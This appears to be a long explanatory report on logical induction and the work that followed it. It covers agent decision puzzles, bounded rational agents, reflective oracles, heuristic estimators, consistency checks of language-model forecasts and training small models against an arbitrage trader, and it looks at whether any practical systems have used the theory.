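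In its October 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI repeated a "very ambitious" benchmark from the year before, "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". Unlike AIXI, a naturalised version would be part of the world it reasons about, and it might meet other agents as capable as itself.

Soares called logical induction a promising step towards this, and a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues explains why. In the limit, a logical inductor's probabilities dominate those of Solomonoff induction, which means that the inductor gives every possible stretch of data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Logical induction therefore offered a replacement for the predictions that AIXI relies on, but not a way to choose actions.

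### Choosing between five dollars and ten

The obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to use it to estimate the reward the agent would get if it took each action, then have the agent take the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this can fail on a very easy choice. Every day the agent chooses between $5 and $10, and it takes the $5 only if the inductor's reward estimate for that action is higher.

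For some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5 every time. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The market cancels such a bet whenever the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets make the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes the $5, and the trader gets its money back and can make the same bets the next day. The logical induction criterion rules out only errors that somebody can profit from forever, and nobody can profit by correcting a forecast about an action the agent never takes.

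A commenter replied that an inductor would solve this puzzle if it immediately gave probability 1 to everything proved so far. That is true, because the value of $10 is easy to prove. But the puzzle is meant to represent harder choices, whose results an agent can't prove and has to learn from experience.

The usual remedy is to experiment, and the agent could do this by taking any action that the inductor considers less than 1 per cent likely. Some bets about the $10 would then pay out, and the agent would learn to take the $10 about 99 per cent of the time. But an agent that makes many decisions may not survive taking a terrible action in 1 per cent of them.

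Experiments can also mislead the agent when its reward depends on what others expect it to do. In a variant of the puzzle, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the inductor's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would collect about $105 a day, and one that reliably took the $10 would collect little more than $10. But a surprise experiment doesn't change that day's prediction, so taking the $10 always pays $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and loses nearly all of the bonus.

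Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns secrets. Suppose the agent sees the result of a daily coin toss and a predictor does not. On heads, the agent receives an extra $100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 on tails. An agent that took the $5 on tails and the $10 on heads would earn $5 and $110, an average of $57.50. But once the agent has seen tails, it can't win the bonus that day, so it takes the $10. It also takes the $10 on heads, so it averages $10. Poker players face the same problem, because a player who always makes the best bet for the cards in hand reveals those cards.

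A standard Bayesian agent could avoid this by choosing a policy in advance, using the beliefs it held before the toss. Decision theorists call this approach updateless. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same under logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from a prior that the agent can go back to.

These results count as progress because they belong to decision theory, where MIRI had predicted new work, and because logical inductors made it possible to describe the failing agents exactly. Garrabrant, one of the paper's authors, thought both obstacles would also arise in other frameworks. Still, seven months after the announcement, he was explaining why the most natural use of the theorem in decision theory did not work.

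### An agent that must test what it rejects

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer developed the most complete response in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They kept logical induction's idea of judging a reasoner against every sufficiently fast program, but dropped the probabilities and judged the agent's decisions directly. They considered building an agent that maximises expected reward according to a logical inductor, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions. They also thought a theory of rationality should not require random experiments.

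In their theory, an agent faces a new set of options each day. It chooses one, estimates its reward eₜ as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward rₜ. The theory says nothing about what the other options would have paid. The agent is compared with a list of programs called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option every day and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

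- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the average of eₜ − rₜ is not above zero.
- **Coverage:** the agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when hₜ is greater than eₜ. If it rejects the same hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have followed the hypothesis's recommendation on a set M of test days, with results bad enough that the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those test days heads towards minus infinity on the days of rejection.

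This solves the simple choice between $5 and $10. Count $10 as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. An agent that always takes the $5 and expects 0.5 meets the first condition. But the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" has a higher estimate every day, so the agent has to test it. Each test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the total difference between the rewards and the hypothesis's estimates stays at zero, and the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's own estimate must be at least 1. To avoid overestimating, it must also receive an average reward of 1, which requires taking the $10 on nearly every day.

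#### The auction

Oesterheld and his colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some money and bids up to the reward it promises, but never more than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose the agent can take a certain 0.6 or gamble on a distant binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis recommends the gamble and promises 0.9, while another recommends the safe option and promises 0.6. The first hypothesis wins initially, but it pays 0.9 each time for a gamble worth about 0.5 on average and soon runs out of money. The second then wins, pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back.

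The agent gives each hypothesis a small allowance so that bad luck never shuts one out for good. On day n, for example, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even the rash one will eventually be able to bid again. If it is first on the list and has nothing left on day 1,000, it needs until about day 1,800 to save 0.6. But the allowances for all the hypotheses on day 1,000 add up to less than 0.002, and the daily total keeps shrinking, so the agent's average overestimate goes to zero.

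An auction takes much less computation than the market in *Logical Induction*, which has to search for prices that balance every trader's orders. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, a BRIA needs only slightly longer, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and his colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no BRIA can run within the hypotheses' own limit. The comparison with *Logical Induction* isn't quite fair, because a BRIA does not have to keep its beliefs about many related sentences consistent.

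#### What the agents learn

A BRIA that covers all fast hypotheses learns to do at least as well as any option with a guaranteed reward, provided that a fast program can find the option and calculate the guarantee. It also learns the value of gambles that only look random. For example, suppose a BRIA repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a gamble whose reward is a digit of pi. If no fast program can predict when the digits will be unusually high or low, the BRIA learns to choose the gamble when the safe option's reward is below 0.5 and the safe option when its reward is above 0.5.

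The theory can also handle a choice that standard decision theory cannot. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its program would know what it was about to choose, and so have a reason to choose the other option. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

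The theory leaves Garrabrant's harder problems unsolved. When the reward depends on a prediction, the guarantee helps only if the predictor also predicts the agent's tests. In the example with the secret coin, a BRIA has to take the $10 when the coin lands tails, because a hypothesis that predicts a $10 reward there is always right. The theory therefore avoids counterfactual reasoning where possible but doesn't explain how to reason counterfactually.

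The theory does produce a result in game theory, another of the fields that MIRI had named. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player nothing. Under some well-known theories of learning, the players always end up defecting. Two BRIAs can instead learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also come arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than 0.2 on average, and the theorem does not determine which pattern to expect.

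Like logical inductors, BRIAs are guaranteed to behave well only in the long run. Oesterheld and his colleagues say that no theory could tell someone in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. Their criterion covers decisions, and they leave open whether a stronger version would also imply the kind of coherent beliefs that logical inductors have.

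### Another route to an agent inside its world

MIRI does not appear to have met its benchmark for 2020. In 2019, its paper *Embedded Agency* still described logical induction as an early attempt at one part of the problem. Some later work on ideal agents that are part of their world instead uses reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and others described in 2015, before logical induction.

A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program can consult the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a theory of agents that learn among other agents, explains how the oracle handles a "liar" program. The program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the oracle answers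 randomly, giving each answer with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that threshold the rules allow either answer. A logical inductor handles paradoxical sentences similarly, by keeping their prices close to the threshold.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses such an oracle to repair a weakness in Solomonoff induction. Suppose every even bit in a sequence copies the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to. Its benchmarks are complete theories of the data, and no computable theory covers the odd bits.

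With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can use the predictor's forecasts. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the copying rule on even bits and repeats the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. The predictor can do only a limited amount worse than any hypothesis on its list, and its forecasts differ from this hypothesis's only on even bits, so its total error on the even bits is limited whatever the odd bits are.

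The same argument works for rules that only restrict a probability to a range. If a rule can be described in K bits, and dₜ is the distance between the forecast and the permitted range at step t, then

2 × expected total of dₜ² ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C were 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range would be at most about 3,500, however long the sequence. The logical induction criterion alone gives no limit of this kind. But a logical inductor is computable, while Kusum's predictor needs an oracle whose answers a program can at best approximate in the limit.

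Kusum takes little from logical induction. She borrows a definition from *Logical Induction*, a threshold that rises gradually instead of jumping, and compares her calibration results with the paper's. Her predictor's weighted average error always goes to zero, as long as the forecasts being tested keep coming. The general guarantee for logical inductors is weaker, but Kusum's predictor has an easier task because it always sees one bit before predicting the next. She traces the use of continuous tests to earlier research on calibration and on "defensive forecasting", in which a forecaster chooses probabilities that prevent any continuous betting strategy from making unlimited gains. Both theories therefore draw on the same earlier research, so some of their similarities don't show that one came from the other.

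Kusum also describes Vadim Kosoy's 2017 theorem about incomplete models, which are theories that specify some features of the data and leave others open. Kosoy represents each model as a set of probability distributions, closed under mixing, and constructs a forecaster that, given a countable list of models, learns to respect every one that is true of the data. Kusum's models are a special case of Kosoy's, but she proves the result for the Solomonoff-style predictor and adds the limit on its errors.

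### Estimates for a single quantity

Paul Christiano, who reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy in 2016, later took a different approach to mathematical uncertainty at the Alignment Research Center. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians make rough estimates, treating two quantities as independent until someone argues that they are related.

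Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a simple example. A number N near 10^100 has about a one in 230 chance of being prime, and so does N + 2. If the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime about once in 53,000 cases. But if N is prime it must be odd, so N + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to about one in 26,500, and accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on would adjust it again.

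Christiano and his colleagues want to define a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that would take a mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments and return a best guess at its value. This is much closer than logical induction to what the philosopher David Corfield asked for in 2016, because it would apply to a particular claim and show which argument had changed the estimate. Christiano and his colleagues also distinguish their kind of reasoning from running experiments, whereas a logical inductor learns largely from how similar claims turned out.

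They have not found a satisfactory estimator. They show that one simple attempt is inadequate, and their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments mathematicians find valid without also accepting spurious ones. Logical induction did solve the problem it was designed for, so the two projects are at different stages.

Later work has proposed more conditions that an estimator should meet. Eric Neyman, in a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies estimates for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Two of his conditions are that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and that estimates should be consistent with whatever has a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example,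 if it expects further arguments to raise its estimate by 10 on average, it should raise the estimate by 10 now.

Logical inductors already satisfy a related condition. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an inductor's probability for a statement roughly equals the probability it expects to assign later. But this resemblance doesn't mean that heuristic estimation grew out of logical induction. Both 2024 works describe a 2012 piece by Terence Tao, which used the presumption of independence to explain why the abc conjecture is plausible, as perhaps the closest earlier work outside their own line of research.

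### Later questions about the criterion

Some theorists examined the logical induction criterion and found that it rules out any market whose prices never change. Suppose there is a series of coin tosses whose results the axioms do not constrain. The first m tosses have 2^m possible results, whose prices should add up to $1, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/2^m dollars. A trader works through the possible results for every m, buying $1 worth of shares in one result each day and selling them the next. Because prices never change, the trader gets its dollar back every time and never risks more than $1. But for each m, there is a day when it holds at least 2^m shares, each worth $1 in a world that is still plausible. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the trader's possible gains are unlimited, and it exploits the market.

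A logical inductor's prices approach fixed limits, which are supposed to be its best possible beliefs. Oddly, a reasoner that held those beliefs from the start would fail the criterion. One possible response is to stop counting gains that appear only in a vanishingly unlikely world, or only for a day at a time. The result contributes to the metamathematics that Soares had predicted, but it also suggests that the criterion does not quite capture good reasoning.

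*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies a different gap. Logical induction gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do, and no useful estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task. This matters for Soares's example of an AI system that watches someone make a losing move in chess. To conclude that the player made a mistake, the system needs some idea of what a person with limited time is likely to miss. The theory describes what a reasoner must eventually notice, but not what it will miss on a given day.

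### What depends on the theorem, and who did the work

One way to test whether a later result depends on the theorem in *Logical Induction* is to ask whether it would fail if the theorem were false. Garrabrant's two obstacles would lose much of their interest, because they concern agents built from logical inductors. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* also uses the theory closely, restating the algorithm as a pair of rules that determine prices and traders' wealth from each other. But the theorems about BRIAs would stand, since they have their own construction and proofs, and Oesterheld and his colleagues say only that logical induction partly inspired the work. Kusum's theorems would also stand. Levine cites logical induction only in passing.

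The work that depends most on the theorem also tends to come from people close to MIRI. Garrabrant and his four coauthors on *Logical Induction* all worked there. Abram Demski was at MIRI when he developed BRIAs with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who were at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano had written an earlier paper with MIRI researchers on cooperation between programs, and MIRI had submitted a draft by Kosoy as one of its own results in 2016. Kusum did her research on a fellowship with mentors from AIXI Labs. Ties to MIRI don't make a theorem less true, but colleagues have more reasons to extend each other's work than strangers do. The BRIA paper is therefore the best evidence that the ideas could spread, since two of its three authors worked outside MIRI and it appeared at an academic conference.

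No one seems to have published a machine-checked proof of logical induction, in which software verifies every step. Such a proof would be especially useful because the paper is long and apparently never went through a journal's review. Related results have already been checked this way. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies both incompleteness theorems with Lean 4, a program for checking proofs. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues also used Lean 4 to verify results about cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and automated the writing of proofs for particular pairs.

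## Whether practical AI systems have used it

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", so their theorem would not be undermined if nobody had built a product on one. A lack of products would matter more to the case for funding, which rested partly on the claim that the theory would eventually affect how people build AI.

Developers of a practical system could draw on *Logical Induction* in three ways, which differ greatly in value as evidence. In direct use, they run the algorithm or an approximation to it. In derived use, they develop a training method or a measure from the logical induction criterion. The weakest connection is motivation, in which they cite the paper to support an idea that rests on other work.

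### The hope for new ensemble methods

In a note to its 2016 announcement, MIRI said that Solomonoff induction, though also impractical, had given rise to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and often work well. It thought the differences between Solomonoff induction and logical induction pointed towards new ensemble methods for logical uncertainty.

Garrabrant and colleagues contrast the traders in a logical inductor with the members of an ordinary ensemble, which all make predictions. Ten weather models might each give a chance of rain, and the ensemble gives more weight to those that have been right more often. A trader doesn't need to predict the weather. If contracts on "rain" and "no rain" together cost 90 cents, it can buy both and make 10 cents, because one of them will pay a dollar. A new kind of ensemble could therefore use very simple traders as members, each correcting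 one kind of mistake in the combined forecast. An engineer could try this without running the original algorithm, so it would count as derived use.

Three searches for practical uses of logical induction, two in an archive of scientific preprints and one on the wider web, found no ensemble method described as derived from it. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not include ensemble methods by name. MIRI's comparison also gave Solomonoff generous credit. Ensemble methods share his idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalising complicated ones, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that engineers got the idea from him.

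### What it would cost to run

Each day the algorithm tries lists of prices one at a time, checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. Suppose it tried only whole-cent prices, of which there are 101 from $0 to $1, on a computer making a billion checks a second. The table shows how long it would take to try every list for one day.

| Sentences | Price lists | Checks | Time |
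|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 40,804 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | About 10 billion | About 340 billion | Under 6 minutes |
| 10 | About 10^20 | About 10^23 | About 3.6 million years |

The search might stop early by luck, but whole cents are also far too coarse. On day 10, the firm is allowed to gain at most 2^(−10) dollars, or about a tenth of a cent. Suppose its order for a sentence shifts steadily from buying one share to selling one as the price rises from 49 to 51 cents. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share, and gains about 25 cents if the sentence is true. The gain stays within the limit only if the price is within about two thousandths of a cent of 50 cents, where the firm doesn't trade. That requires a grid of about 25,600 prices per sentence, and going through all the lists for just five sentences would take about 11 million years.

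A cleverer search could do much better than this, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions to make the theory clear, not to make the algorithm fast. But the list of traders would still be a problem, because the market adds only one trader each day. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a program of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, could come after roughly 10^30 others. Any trader with a sophisticated strategy would join the market far too late to be useful.

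One programmer has nevertheless written the algorithm in Python to explain it to software engineers. The program searches for prices by brute force, as in the paper, but the user supplies the traders, because listing every possible program would have made testing impractical. In one demonstration, a trader's order for the sentence "Socrates is a man" was

8 − 10 × price

shares, with a limit of one share bought or sold. The program correctly set the price at 80 cents, where the trader does nothing.

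Another demonstration gave the program three observations, the last of which was "Socrates is a man". The program still priced that sentence at zero because none of its three traders bet on it. The full algorithm would eventually include a trader that bought the sentence at such a low price. This is direct use, but only as a teaching aid, since the program computed nothing that its user did not already know.

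A fast method would also count as direct use if its designers could show that it approximated a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers would relate fast methods to logical inductors in this way. Their example was Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes, a practical method for training neural networks that researchers can relate to exact Bayesian inference. The three searches found no comparable approximation to a logical inductor.

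### Scoring forecasts by a bettor's profit

The logical induction criterion judges a reasoner by how much a bettor could win from it, and researchers now judge language models in a similar way. They can check whether a model's forecasts about 2028 contradict each other without waiting until 2028 to see which were right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading on them.

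They imagine that the model's probabilities are prices set by an automated dealer, which pays traders for improving its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives

- ln q − ln p dollars if the event happens;
- ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it does not.

Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader moves both prices to 50 per cent. The trader then loses about 18 cents on the winning party and gains about 22 cents on the losing one, making a profit of about 4 cents whoever wins.

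This measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. If a claim and its negation have probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent, the total is 10 points too high and the trader makes a profit of about 1 cent. The profit rises to nearly 6 cents if the probabilities are 89 and 1 per cent, where the total is 10 points too low. Measuring only how far the total is from 100 per cent would give both cases the same score.

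Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without asking them to reason step by step first. They checked whether the models' forecasts were consistent across ten kinds of logical relation, using 5,000 sets of related questions for most of the models. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all had known answers by the time of the study, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but other checks were only weakly related to accuracy.

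The correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate, because a more capable model may be better at both. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until a trader can no longer profit from them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program had used, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

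A logical inductor must also resist traders that learn from how earlier claims turned out. ArbitrageForecaster only removes contradictions among a few answers, and it can do so by moving a correct answer towards a wrong one.

The measure does not derive from logical induction. Paleka and colleagues present it as an improvement on consistency checks that Fluri and others proposed in 2023, and they take the automated dealer from earlier research on prediction markets, including work by Robin Hanson in 2002. The idea that a bettor can exploit a contradiction goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. Researchers could have built this test even if nobody had written *Logical Induction*, so it does not count as derived use, despite its resemblance to the criterion.

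### Training a model against a trader

The best candidate for derived use is *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a September 2026 preprint in which Dragonevskiy trains small language models to resist a trader. He names two sources for the idea of beliefs suited to a reasoner with limited computing power: logical induction, and work by Steurer and Boaz Barak, the computer scientist whose proposal Tao had mentioned in 2016. "We borrow both intuitions", he writes.

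Dragonevskiy borrows the idea of limiting the trader, but he limits it differently. A trader in *Logical Induction* must compute its trades quickly, but it has unlimited time to profit from them. Dragonevskiy's trader can bet on only a few related claims at once and must be certain of an immediate profit. For example, if a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 60 per cent, the trader sells half a share in each. It receives 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, for a profit of 10 cents. This is an ordinary Dutch book, and none of the theorems about logical inductors applies to it. The preprint therefore falls somewhere between derived use and motivation.

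#### The first measurements

Dragonevskiy first tested whether there was a problem worth fixing. He measured four models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), having decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median profit was below 5 cents for every model. The highest median was 2.4 cents.

He accepted this result on the measure he had chosen, but found larger profits on particular kinds of bet. The models often gave different probabilities for the same claim when he asked for "yes or no" in Russian and "true or false" in English. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but for mountain heights and river lengths the median profit was between 43 and 48 cents, close to the maximum of 50. Because he looked for these patterns after his original test had failed, they were only a reason for new experiments,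 and he set new pass marks before running those.

He also gives a reason to expect such inconsistency even in a model that has learned its training text perfectly. Suppose half the text is by an author who asserts a claim and half is by an author who denies it, and they write in different styles. A model that predicts text well should give the claim a high probability after a question in the first author's style and a low one after a question in the second's. If those probabilities are 70 and 30 per cent, a trader can buy a share in the claim at the lower price, sell one at the higher price and make 40 cents. More text of the same kind would not remove the conflict, because both answers are correct predictions about the text. But a user who wants to know whether the claim is true needs one answer, because the style of the question is no evidence either way.

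#### What training changed

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy rewarded the smallest model for correct answers and penalised it by the trader's profit. The trader's median profit from contradictions on new material fell to 0.3 cents, compared with 33 cents for models trained only on correct answers. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers to questions that required a chain of reasoning were no better than guesses. Some of its answers were consistent only because it gave everything a probability near one half, and others were consistent but confidently wrong.

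This resembles the problem that MIRI described in April 2016, when it had one method for respecting logical relations and another for learning how often claims are true. A model can respect logical relations without learning how often claims are true. Dragonevskiy therefore added another penalty, based on the squared difference between the model's probability and the known answer. The table shows the trader's profits in cents, with and without each part of the training.

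| Training | Contradictions (median profit) | Change of format (mean profit) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers only | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers and further penalty | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Correct answers, further penalty and trader | 0.15 | 4.1 |

In the comparison, the further penalty alone more than halved the profit from contradictions, but only the trader reduced the profit from changes of format. Accuracy on new factual questions was about 85 per cent with the full method and 83 per cent with neither the penalty nor the trader, so the greater consistency did not reduce accuracy. Dragonevskiy had required at least eight of the ten runs to meet the standard for stability, and eight did.

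The benefit also spread a little beyond the bets used in training. The model became more consistent about chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C", although the trader had never bet on them. This contradicted Dragonevskiy's own prediction that training on simple bets would not improve more complicated ones. The first experiment showed no clear improvement on claims joined by "and". The benefit spread less widely than the many properties that Garrabrant and colleagues derived from their criterion, but further than it did with ArbitrageForecaster.

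In another experiment, a small neural network learned to find profitable bets. It divided its money among four real opportunities and four decoys that only looked like contradictions. Its inputs included the prices and superficial features of the wording, such as whether a sentence contained a negation, but not which claims were true. The share of its money on real opportunities rose from about half to three quarters. This is the closest any of these methods comes to MIRI's idea of a participant that corrects a forecast without making one. But the network is the only trader, so this is not yet an ensemble.

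#### How much the results show

The method worked less well on the model with 7 billion parameters. Profits from contradictions disappeared and those from changes of format roughly halved, but the experiment failed its tests for accuracy and stability. One of four runs did little better than chance on factual questions. Dragonevskiy thinks the settings need retuning for each model size.

A more basic problem is that a model can avoid contradictions by being certain of everything. Before any of this training, the trader made very little profit from the 7-billion-parameter model, which was almost totally confident on most questions. The trader's profit doesn't show whether a model knows the answers or is completely confident in wrong ones. Dragonevskiy says his method does nothing to stop models from making up facts.

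The work has a single author and uses small models, and others have not yet had time to replicate it. It shows that the idea of a limited trader can be turned into a working training method, but not that the method needed the 2016 theorem or that any company uses it.

### Other methods that use markets

A market inside an AI system is not in itself a sign of MIRI's influence. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), one language model acts as a market maker and gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and other models respond as traders. The experiments measure how much this improves accuracy for GPT, Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. These traders respond to an argument, whereas the traders in a logical inductor are simple programs whose orders the market can calculate in advance.

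*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It cites a 2001 paper on market-based reinforcement learning by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber. Researchers were using markets to train AI systems 15 years before *Logical Induction*, so a new market-based method could easily be based on that older work instead.

The searches did not establish whether either of these 2025 papers cites *Logical Induction*. A citation would show at least motivation, but a paper would count as derived use only if some part of its method came from the criterion.

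### Systems that prove theorems

Software that proves theorems or judges conjectures seems the most natural place to use a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a program working on Goldbach's conjecture could use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other facts were likely to be relevant, and occasionally spend some of its computing time training the inductor further. They called such ideas "purely speculative".

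A program searching for a proof of a particular statement needs useful guesses about what to try next, and it needs them within hours or days. A logical inductor doesn't guarantee this, so developers of such programs have good reason to use other methods.

It is still unclear whether practical AI systems have used logical induction, because the searches did not cover the papers that describe these systems. Even if none of those papers cites *Logical Induction*, that would show only that people can build such systems without it. The theory might still help someone work out when to trust a system's confidence in an unproved claim. A citation would also not show that the theory had made the system any safer.

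### What the searches could have missed

The searches found only one paper, Dragonevskiy's preprint, that clearly names logical induction as a source for a practical method, which was the test for influence. They did not cover every paper that cites *Logical Induction*, though a citation index would have made that possible, so they could have missed a paper that uses the criterion under another name or mentions it only in a technical appendix. They also could not have found unpublished work inside companies, or an engineer who learned from the theory without citing it.

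These gaps matter less for direct use than for the other kinds of influence. The published algorithm's computing requirements are a strong reason to think that no practical system runs it as written, even without a longer search. An approximation or a derived method could need much less computation, so the failure to find more of them is weaker evidence that no others exist.
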